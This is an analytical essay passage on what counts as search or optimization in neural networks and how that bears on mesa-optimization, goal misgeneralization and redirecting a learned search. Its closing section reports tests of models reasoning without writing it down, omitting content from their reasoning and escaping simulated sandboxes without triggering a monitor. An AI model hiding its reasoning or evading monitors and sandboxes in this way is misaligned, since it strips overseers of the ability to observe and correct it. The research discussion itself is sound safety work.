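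Finding an explicit objective might also let a researcher tell what a network is optimizing for before it acts, or give the network a different goal. *Searching for Searching for Search* warns that many processes that count as search have no overarching goal, so finding such a process may not bring these benefits.

Behaviour alone is poor evidence of an agent's objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails to reach its goal in a grid world because it is wrong about the layout, though its moves may still make sense given what it believes. The paper therefore decodes the agent's internal map from its activations and judges its moves against that map.

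The main argument for a looser definition is that a system can be dangerous without searching. Demski distinguishes selection, in which a system can try out options and get feedback on each, from control, in which it follows a single course and every decision affects the outcome. A heat-seeking missile is a controller. It may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but it is not an optimizer under the strict definition if it steers by a formula instead of comparing possible courses. Demski argues that a powerful controller of this kind could be severely misaligned. But it would not explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can safely misbehave.

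A strict definition may also miss the kinds of search that networks can learn. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer cannot run the same layer twice in one forward pass, so it would have to learn a separate copy of an evaluation function for each stage that used one. This makes it less likely to score one complete plan after another. A network might also search over things other than plans. A chess player, for example, can look for threats, each of which rules out every plan that fails to deal with it. A researcher who looked only for complete plans with scores would miss this kind of search.

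*Searching for Searching for Search* suggests looking for separate steps of search, such as generating, eliminating, comparing and selecting options. The Sokoban networks do all four. Path merging has a clear selection step, but its merges combine sets of nodes without eliminating or comparing routes. The climb through a tree does none of the four. Looking for these steps avoids deciding whether a whole network counts as a mesa-optimizer, but it does not show whether the network has an objective or what that objective is.

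## Definitions based on behaviour instead of internal procedure

A researcher has to look inside the network to apply Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and the result can still depend on how strictly one reads "search" and "explicitly represented". Other accounts define optimization mainly by what a system brings about, whatever algorithm it uses. They can cover procedures that match no textbook algorithm, but they risk also covering objects that don't optimize anything.

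### Bottle caps, livers and backups

Under the simplest behavioural definition, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. One of the two counterexamples in Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* is the bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues later borrowed. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with a cap than without one, but the cap is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

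Filan admits that an extra condition could exclude the cap. A system would count as an optimizer only if calling it one is the simplest way to describe it, and a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object. Filan's liver, the other counterexample, has no such simple description. Without a liver, Filan would die and stop earning money, and hardly anything else the liver could do would lead to a much higher bank balance. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes Filan's bank balance.

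The comparison can also fail to identify real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person decides to do something without knowing that someone else would have made them do it had they decided otherwise. In a Sokoban version, a conventional solver would take over if the network were missing or played at random. The boxes would reach the targets either way, so the network would make no difference to the outcome, even though it would plan exactly as it does without the backup solver.

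Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm, ideally so that people can recognize an optimizer without running it. In a later review of the post, Filan wrote that nobody, to Filan's knowledge, had developed such a definition.

### Robust movement toward a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from any state in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes whatever is changing, so for Sokoban it consists of the network and the board together.

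A capped bottle fails this test because the cap does not put spilled water back. A ball in a valley passes because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Flint accepts that the ball passes and treats robustness as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from changes in its position and speed, but not from a change in the shape of the valley.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that the same physical system may or may not show goal-directed behaviour, depending on where the observer draws the boundary of the agent. When many initial states lead to one goal, the part under observation loses information about where it started. The laws of physics are reversible, so this loss results from how the observer describes the system.

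For the Sokoban agent, the target states are boards with every box on a target, and the basin contains the boards from which the agent reaches them. A researcher could measure the basin by moving a box, shifting the player or adding a wall partway through a level, then counting how often the agent still succeeds. Each change would have to leave the level solvable. For example, the researcher couldn't move a box into a corner that has no target, because no player could get it out.

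Existing results suggest that the basin is fairly large. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied rerouted its plans around new walls. It also formed plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, and even on boards without a player. Their steering experiments disturbed the network instead of the board, and the agent still solved most of the levels. However, they steered it toward another workable route, so this does not show how well it would recover from arbitrary damage.

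Whether a path-merging transformer counts as an optimizing system depends largely on what the system includes. One forward pass outputs a single node. Suppose a program feeds each output back to the network as the next starting point. If someone changes the current node to another one from which a path leads to the goal, the network can compute a new next step from there. The network and the program together therefore form an optimizing system, as long as the network can solve the remaining problem.

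The computation inside a single forward pass is less robust. On the eight-node graph from the first section, B's set contains the goal E after two merges. If a researcher deletes E from B's set, another full merge restores E, because B's set still includes C and D, whose sets contain E. If the researcher adds E to F's set, E stays there, because merges never remove nodes, and two branches then appear to reach the goal. In its ideal form, path merging can recover from missing nodes but not from false ones, whereas the Sokoban network can erase routes that run into walls. Both interventions are worth trying on a trained transformer, where merges are less regular.

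### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a comparison of two hypotheses, that the system is an agent or that it is a device. An agent usually chooses the best action for some goal but occasionally acts at random, while a device responds to its inputs by a mechanical rule. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method gives a probability that the observed system is an agent.

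The comparison uses Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) / P(device | moves) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(moves | agent) / P(moves | device)].

Suppose a path-merging transformer picks the correct branch at ten two-way forks in a row. If each correct choice has a probability of 0.9 under the agent hypothesis and 0.5 under the device hypothesis, the observations favour the agent hypothesis by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. But a device hypothesis that included path merging would predict the choices at least as well. The outcome would then depend on the prior probabilities, which are higher for simpler descriptions. "It goes to the named node" is probably simpler than a full account of the merges, so the transformer would count as an agent. The bottle cap would count as a device, because adding a goal to the description of a rigid object explains nothing more about it.

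Filan objects to definitions that depend on whether an observer can usefully predict a system from its mechanism. Anyone who has the source code can compute what the program will do, so the program would stop counting as an optimizer as soon as someone read the code. Orseau and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it favours simple descriptions regardless of what a particular observer knows.

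MacDermott and colleagues developed a related measure that gives a score instead of a probability. In simplified notation, the score for a given goal is

G = max over β of E[ Σ_t ( log p_β(d_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ],

where d_t is the system's choice at step t, n_t is the number of options, and p_β(d_t) is the probability of that choice for a model agent pursuing the goal. The parameter β controls how strongly this agent prefers better options. The score therefore measures how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. For a mouse that can turn left or right and goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it is 0.19. For one that always does so, it is log 2, or 0.69.

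A bottle cap has only one option, so it scores log 1, or zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs toward it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give the mouse that runs away a negative score.

To apply the measure to the path-merging transformer, a researcher has to include the goal node from the input in the outcome. Otherwise the network may seem aimless, because it goes to a different node in every problem. With the goal included, a network that always picks the only correct branch at a two-way fork scores 0.69 per fork. One that picks correctly 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as the mouse.

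A Sokoban agent can move in four directions, so its highest possible score is log 4, or about 1.39, per move. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start, which would lower its score because a model agent designed to solve the level quickly would not do this. Yet evidence from inside the network suggests that circling gives the agent time to improve its plan. A better model agent would also need time to plan, but a researcher may only know to include that need after looking inside the network.

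The calculation would also be difficult. It requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be intractable in large environments. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares, and even a small Sokoban room has far more states.

Even a perfect score may not identify a system's ultimate goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome T only through intermediate states S, the system is at least as goal-directed toward S as toward T. A Sokoban agent whose only goal is the final reward will therefore also appear goal-directed toward the box positions that produce it. This can be useful because an observer can find evidence of a goal before the distant outcome occurs.

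Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as trying to get there. The graph equivalent is a fork where every branch leads to the goal. Balanced graphs avoid this problem when only one branch leads to the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely an observer should specify a goal. "Reach E" and "reach E by a shortest route" predict the same choices on many graphs, and an observer can distinguish them only on graphs with routes of different lengths.

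### Trying out options and accepting new goals

Demski and John Wentworth propose accounts that require more than a good outcome but don't require a particular algorithm. Demski distinguishes selection, in which a system tries out options before committing to one, from control, in which it commits to each step as it goes.

The Sokoban agent does both selection and control. Its moves are a form of control because it cannot undo a bad push. But in levels where a promising first push would block a corridor, the agent often drops that push if it has extra thinking time before it moves. This is evidence of selection, and a researcher can measure it by varying the thinking time and recording when the first move changes.

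A path-merging transformer chooses between successors within a forward pass. If it then writes its route one node at a time, each written node commits it to a branch. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a researcher can't run it for longer. They would have to read out the preferred successor after each layer and alter the sets to check whether the test on them determines the final choice.

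The bottle cap does neither, because it has no options. A reader of Filan's post suggested requiring a system to sense something, have at least two possible actions, and link its actions to what it senses in a way that tends to increase an objective. A thermostat meets these conditions and is a standard example of control. But *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that the boundary between search and control is blurred, partly because a fixed number of layers can only approximate a search of unlimited length. A network may do this with a chain of rules of thumb, and a controller might be described the same way.

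Wentworth describes general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. The process can also call itself on smaller problems that come up along the way. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding such a process inside a trained network and giving it a new goal.

This account covers some methods that few people would call search. Gauss–Jordan elimination, for example, solves systems of linear equations by eliminating one unknown at a time, without testing any candidate solution. One critic therefore preferred to treat search as a special case of optimization. Wentworth uses "search" and "optimization" almost as synonyms, and considers general problem-solving more important than the number of candidates a method evaluates.

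The test is whether the system still works when only its goal is changed. A path-merging transformer accepts any node in the graph as its goal, so it passes the test for a narrow class of problems. It can't accept goals such as "reach E without passing through C" or "visit D first". *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* suggests that transformers might use path merging in more general reasoning, storing for each fact the set of facts that follow from it. This would be closer to Wentworth's idea if the same mechanism worked for many kinds of problem.

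The Sokoban agent accepts new target positions, but its task is always to put boxes on targets. A stronger test would be to activate the network's internal signal for a target at a square that has no target, and check whether the agent pushes a box there. A bottle cap fails because it accepts no goal.

Critics object that efficient search depends on shortcuts designed for one goal. The chess engine Stockfish uses estimates of who is likely to win and tables of solved endgames, which would be little help if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied to a similar objection that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a maze search can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a quick estimate of the path length between any two points. A network whose shortcuts depend less on its goal should cope better with a new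 goal.

### A lookup table with perfect answers

Suppose a program has searched every possible Sokoban board of a certain size and stored the best move for each in a table. A second program can then play perfectly by looking up the current board in the table, without doing any search of its own. This is an extreme case of amortized computation, because all the computation took place in advance.

| Account | Result for the table | What could tell it apart from a program that searches |
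|---|---|---|
| Flint | An optimizing system, because it recovers from any change that leads to another listed, solvable board | Boards or rules missing from the table |
| Orseau and colleagues | Probably an agent, because a goal describes the moves more simply than the table does | Nothing, if the program makes the same moves |
| Demski | A controller, because it retrieves a move without trying out others | More time to think, which never changes the table's answer |
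| Wentworth | Not a general-purpose search, because it serves only one goal | A new goal |

Whether the first two results are mistakes depends on what the definition is for. Someone trying to keep the boxes off the targets would face the same difficulty whether the opponent used a table or a search. Defenders of behavioural accounts can therefore argue that both are optimizers. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes two reasons why something may be good at achieving an outcome: predictions may guide its behaviour, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it achieves the outcome. An earlier search selected the table's moves, and nothing makes predictions during play.

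Flint also treats retargetability, or whether a small change to a system gives it a new target, as a matter of degree. A programmer can give A* a new destination by changing one input, but has to recompute and replace a large share of the table's entries to give it a new goal. This difference lies in how the systems work inside, though its effects are easy to observe.

In practice, such tables are usually too large to store. For one fixed graph of eight nodes, a table needs at most 56 entries, one for each ordered pair of different nodes. But there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, ways to place one-way edges between eight labelled nodes, and a table covering all of them would need a separate set of entries for each. A small network that succeeds on a random sample of such graphs cannot have stored the entries for all of them.

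This reply rules out a complete table but does not show that the network searches. The network could instead compare learned coordinates, as on the grids that Roy and Saparov used, without following any edges.

### Predicting untested behaviour

Behavioural definitions group breadth-first search, path merging and distance-based shortest-path methods together if they produce the same results. Such definitions are therefore useful for comparing unfamiliar networks and for studying systems whose weights are unavailable. They also avoid disputes about whether an objective that is implicit in many weights counts as explicit.

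The main weakness of these definitions is that systems that have behaved alike in every test so far can behave differently in the next one. Suppose a path-merging transformer and a table for the eight-node graph both give B as the next step from A to E. If the edge D→E is then replaced with H→E, the transformer reads the new list of edges and should give F, while the table still gives B. A tester would find this difference only by thinking to try the changed graph.

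More tests do not help if they are all of the same kind. In the earlier example where the goal is always the last node on the list, even a million such graphs would not change the relative probability of the two possible objectives under Orseau and colleagues' method.

Researchers can sometimes find such a difference sooner by examining the weights. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, one part of each layer spreads information only between nodes within the network's range, and another part links every node to every other. Strengthening the second part never increases the error on a connected graph, where a path exists between every pair of nodes, but it produces false connections on a graph with separate pieces. Two networks could therefore perform equally well on connected graphs while relying on different parts, and a researcher could predict from the weights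 which would fail on a graph in two separate pieces.

An account based on goals is also little help in predicting where a system's abilities end. It gives no reason to expect a path-merging transformer to fail just beyond a certain lookahead, or the Sokoban agent to fail on large boards because activation fades along long routes.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour in the situations a system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals, which would still predict behaviour, from spurious ones that only fit the original situations. They also say that methods based on a network's internals could have advantages here, but in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

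Rajcic and Søgaard describe another way to improve behavioural tests, which is to measure what an agent can do and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. A Sokoban agent that fails a large level because its routes fade would then not seem indifferent to the goal. But the measurements of ability also come from a limited set of tests.

Examining a network's internals does not solve every problem either. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that trains a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from a network's activations, using example networks trained with sparse and with frequent rewards. Choosing these examples requires assuming what a goal-directed network is, and the classifier may not generalize to other networks. It also has the same difficulty distinguishing between similar goals, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin.

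Some critics go further and deny that optimizers exist outside the observer's mind. One reader of Filan's post compared bacteria with the bubbles in boiling water, which grow, move and divide but no longer seem alive once we understand the physics. Filan replied that an algorithm such as UCB, a rule for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, still seems like optimization even to someone who understands it completely.

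Filan also gives a practical reason to look inside a network. A developer may train a network without realizing that it has learned to optimize something closely related to the intended reward. Behavioural tests require running the network, and a definition is partly meant to help people avoid running systems that optimize. If the network is safe to run in a controlled setting, behavioural tests can be combined with inspection of its internals. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how well goals defined over a network's hidden states predict its choices. For the Sokoban agent, such goals could refer to the routes in its path channels as well as to the boxes on the board.

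## Which parts of the mesa-optimizer argument depend on search

Filan's developer, who trains an optimizer without realizing it, is the case that the argument about mesa-optimizers warns of. Hubinger and colleagues set out that argument in 2019. It has four main premises:

1. Varied tasks favour networks that search for answers at run time over networks that store them.
2. A network that searches has an objective.
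3. This objective can differ from the one the developers intended.
4. Search keeps a network competent in new situations, so it will pursue the wrong objective capably.

If all four hold, training can produce a system that is good at achieving something nobody wanted. Hubinger and colleagues were less sure about the role of search than this outline suggests. They say in a footnote that their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they call it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

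### Why varied tasks might favour search

Picking out good behaviour from all possible behaviour takes work, and either training does this work in advance or the network does it at run time. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits. Suppose that training can supply P bits in total and that the network will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that supplies x bits of its own at run time costs training f(x) bits, and training has to divide the remainder among the N situations. The total for each situation is

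(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The x stands outside the fraction because the network can devote all of its own effort to the situation it is in. If P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², for example, the best choices are:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation from training | Total | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

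Working out answers at run time adds almost nothing when there are ten situations, but with 200, the best result comes from devoting all of training to producing a network that does so. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

The path-finding networks support half of the premise, since variety in the training data does seem to push training away from stored answers. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on hundreds of millions of different graphs, and these networks computed reachable sets anew for each graph. Roy and Saparov trained theirs on a single fixed graph, where a network could store coordinates for the nodes instead.

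Variety does not necessarily push training toward search. In the model, x covers any useful work at run time, including path merging, which does a lot of work but hardly compares alternatives. The assumption that every situation needs its own policy also fails for graphs, since one merging procedure handles them all. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models, which face an endless variety of sums, mostly solve them by combining rules of thumb.

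Training can also fail to find a good procedure even when one exists. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to miss an algorithm whose unfinished versions perform poorly. This may have happened on the larger graphs, where suitable weights existed but fewer and fewer training runs found them. Starting with easy problems helped one language model a great deal, which suggests that the order of the training examples matters as well as their variety.

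A second argument for the premise is that training might favour search if it favours simple networks. A program that can solve any maze is fairly short, while a list of every turn through a large maze is long. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* objects that running the program uses limited computation and memory that could have gone into a better policy, and that gradient descent does not favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up for the loss. The objection applies only to search, so gradient descent might still select for control or other kinds of goal-directed behaviour.

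Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, since they expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics precomputed during training. A fixed number of layers sets a strict limit on running time. It also directly restricts competence by limiting how far ahead the graph transformers and Leela can look.

The Sokoban networks show that search can take less computation than the objection assumes, because they plan a route for each box instead of examining arrangements of the whole board. They also carry a state from one move to the next, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour mesa-optimizers. Among closely studied networks, these come nearest to fitting the definition. This agrees with the prediction but supports it only weakly, because the networks being compared have different designs and perform different tasks.

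All of these networks are small by current standards, and their tasks are narrow. A Sokoban board or a list of edges presents the possible moves and the goal more clearly than most real problems do. Large language models perform much more varied tasks, which on this argument should favour search, but they can also store far more knowledge, which should make search less necessary. The small networks show that training can produce search-like mechanisms, but they give little indication of how often it does so in large models.

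### Objectives, and the wrong ones

Searching and having an objective are less closely linked than the argument requires. Path merging and Sokoban planning meet the definition's requirement of an objective only on a lenient reading. The Sokoban network extends and eliminates routes without a single overall score that would identify its objective. The experiments also don't show whether a searching network would have the same objective in every setting, and that consistency is what makes an objective useful for prediction.

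A network can learn the wrong objective whether or not it searches, because training selects a network by its outputs. More than one objective can produce the same outputs, as in the example of the last node on the list.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that the wrong objective might have an advantage because a proxy, something that usually goes along with the real objective, can save computation. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but a child who cared only about that would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who cares about avoiding pain can skip that calculation. A penalty on running time could make mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, but because proxies save computation, it could also make those that do arise more likely to pursue them.

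The studied mechanisms provide little evidence about this premise. In the graph tasks, the input specified the goal, and the researchers worked hard to remove shortcuts from the training data. The closest example of a proxy is Leela's tendency to choose safe moves, but that could be one rule of thumb among many, so it is not good evidence of a separate objective.

### Staying competent when things change

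Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations, because it computes its behaviour from that objective each time. The Sokoban agents fit this description fairly well, since they can cope with new walls and extra boxes. But they stop playing well in some cases, such as on large boards.

A network that fails in this way is not pursuing a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such failures of capability from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable but acts as if it had a different goal. A capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incapable agent can cause.

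They tested the distinction in a small grid world with the agents-and-devices method of Orseau and colleagues. One policy kept going to where the goal had been during training, and another found the goal wherever it was. The method gave each a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A third policy, which had memorized one route and moved randomly when it started elsewhere, got 0.07.

The limits of path merging and of the Sokoban networks are failures of capability, which by themselves make a system less dangerous. Nobody has reported a network in which researchers both traced a search and showed that it pursued the wrong goal in a new situation. The first half of the fourth premise therefore has support, at least in Sokoban, but there is no evidence yet for the important combination of both halves.

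### Capable failures without search

Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* made an early case against treating search as central. It describes an agent that has a fixed list of situations and a prepared response to each. The example is a lunar lander trained in a world where the landing pad is always red. If the red area is to the left, the lander fires its left thruster at 45 per cent and its right at 50. If the red area is to the right, it reverses these figures, and if the red area is directly below, it fires both at 35. The lander never compares possible actions. If it is placed above a red crater and a blue landing pad, it will steer competently into the crater.

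Such a simple agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so Barnett imagines one that can call on powerful subroutines, including one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that finding a route involves search. Barnett replied that the search works as intended and that the fault lies in the outer list of responses, which calls the route finder in the wrong situation. Someone who inspected the route finder would therefore find nothing wrong with it.

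Langosco and colleagues then produced capable failures in trained networks. In the video game CoinRun, an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. In a maze, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests with keys, but it trained in levels where keys were scarce. Given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, and it occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory.

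In a further test of the CoinRun agent's goal, researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. One output of the agent's network estimates future reward, and this estimate was highest next to that wall. The agent nevertheless ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. As with Leela's value output, this estimate did not determine which goal the agent pursued.

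Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. Their agents were feedforward networks, which have no state to carry a plan from one move to the next. This makes search less likely but does not rule it out, and an agent that solves unfamiliar mazes needs some way to find a route. Running to the right in CoinRun is much simpler, so CoinRun is the better example of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal without search.

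Later work has examined these failures in more detail:

- *Training data.* Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go back for the coin after further training in the changed levels, without any information about rewards there. The ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, little more than the baseline of 55.50.
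- *Switching between goals.* Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze networks and found that it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, predicted its choice in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. This looks like a small version of Barnett's list of situations.
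- *Coherence.* Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered them pairs of objects. One score per object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of pairs left out of the fit. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

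Brown and Young's result most directly weakens the case that the argument depends on search. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar pairs of objects, yet they mostly did, and the researchers could describe those preferences without finding a search inside the network. But consistent choices between two objects in an 8×8 maze are much narrower than a general objective.

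*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known case in the literature comes close to the degree of misgeneralization that a catastrophe would require, and that many cases rely on very simple systems. It adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This is weaker evidence than the smallness of the examples, because a model that can explain a mistake may still make it.

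### What search would add to the danger

Hubinger replied to Barnett that simple examples like the lander may exist, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization. Hubinger remained "pretty uncertain" about this. Another participant asked why humans evolved the ability to search if bundles of heuristics worked as well in complex environments.

The CoinRun agent has one misdirected habit, and a coin or wall in an unusual place is enough to expose it. If a Sokoban agent had learned to put boxes on the wrong squares, it could often plan another route when a new wall blocked its first one, and it would use extra time to plan. Search would make the failure harder to block and make it occur in more situations, even though the wrong goal itself would have come from training on ambiguous levels.

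Hubinger also questioned whether Barnett's agent lacks an objective, since one could say that it optimizes an objective that depends on the situation. He suggested that researchers could read a fixed list of such objectives fairly easily. Barnett objected that one can always invent an objective to fit an agent's behaviour. For example, a calculator can be described as maximizing the probability of displaying whatever it displays, but this doesn't explain how it works. The disagreement matters in practice because an inspection method that looks for a search with a single objective would miss the fault in the lander. Hubinger was more worried about agents whose objective and search keep changing each other.

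The argument depends on search mainly for its claim about competence. Wrong goals can arise without search, and so can a modest ability to pursue them. It is still unknown whether heuristics alone could support the broad competence that would make a wrong goal dangerous, and the graph networks and maze agents are too limited to provide an answer.

### Redirecting a search

If a network does contain a search, its developers might be able to use it to align the network. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes finding the network's search process and its internal concept for what it ought to pursue, such as the user's intention, then setting that concept as the search's target. This would remove the gap between the mesa-objective and the intended one, although someone would still have to choose a good target. The plan relies on the network having concepts that people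 can identify and a search that accepts new goals.

To redirect a path-merging network, one would change the goal rather than the merged sets. The sets describe the graph, so altering them would only make that description false. On the eight-node graph, replacing E with H where the network compares the goal with the sets should redirect it toward F, the first step to H. The sets could stay unchanged because they hardly depend on the goal.

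A user could get the same result by naming H in the input. The internal change would be useful for a network that had learned the wrong rule, such as going to the last node on the list. If a single vector determines where that network goes, overwriting the vector with the named goal would correct the error without retraining.

In the tree network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, what a researcher would need to change to swap the goal depends on the layer. The first layer copies the goal to the last position, so replacing it there should make the network start climbing the tree from a new node. Two layers later, that position also holds part of a path to the old goal, which the researcher would have to replace too. The partial paths at other positions would still be usable, since the network builds them without information about the goal. The experiments described earlier did not include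 either swap.

Changing a partial plan in a Sokoban network can change the agent's route without changing its goal. Bush and colleagues could make their agent take a longer route, but it still put every box on a target. To change the goal, a researcher would have to alter the channels that track the targets, or the kernels that start routes next to them. *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* describes Wentworth's idea of search as working mostly on constraints and subproblems, so replacing the solution to one subproblem would not change the search's goal either.

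The closest direct test comes from the maze network. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the network that track the position of the cheese. They copied these channels' activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, which changed the network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They then raised a single activation, one of 32,768 at that stage, at a position they chose, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

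This control was only partial. The agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues measured success by the average probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also carry information about its position. Mini and colleagues did not establish that the network searches, so the experiment is better evidence that editing can change an internal goal than that it can redirect a search.

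Sandmann and colleagues changed a preference in Leela instead of a target, and Leela did better on some puzzles but worse on others. A network that combines many considerations may have no single goal to replace.

Critics of Wentworth's proposal raise a related problem. A model with limited computation might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the important work would be generating them. A new test for choosing the final plan could only select from plans that the old heuristics had generated. The Sokoban kernels illustrate this, because they start routes only from boxes and targets. If a researcher changed how the network chooses among finished routes, it would still not generate a route to an ordinary square.

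Redirecting a search is also difficult because one part of a system may call it many times with different subgoals. Wentworth would redirect only the outermost call and let the search keep setting its own subgoals, but researchers would need to know which call is the outermost. Critics also prefer methods that can use partial knowledge of a network, such as a warning that it is processing information about a dangerous subject. Redirecting a search requires much more complete knowledge, and researchers only partly understand even a maze network with 3.5 million parameters.

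### Reasoning that models do not write down

The most capable current models do much of their visible reasoning in text that they write before answering. A monitor can read this text, but it can't see a search within a forward pass. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

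In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

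These results weaken the reassuring argument that models can do only trivial work without writing it down, so any long search would probably leave traces in the text. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes is not trivial, but solving it does not by itself show internal search. The student's time measures how hard the problem is for a person, and a model may solve it another way. It may recognize the type of problem, combine many rules of thumb or run a parallel procedure that considers no alternatives.

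AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards, which refused in 64 per cent of all runs. Because the researchers set the task, the result is evidence about the model's competence but not about whether it has an objective of its own.

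OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity, meaning the model predicted text better before any further training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model.

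This finding does not by itself show internal search either. A model can predict text better by storing more knowledge, using better heuristics or computing more in each forward pass, and perplexity does not distinguish between these. The effect of architecture is more suggestive. draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. If so, the fixed depth that stopped the graph transformers from looking further ahead would restrict it much less. The extra loops could extend a search, but they could equally apply longer chains of learned rules.
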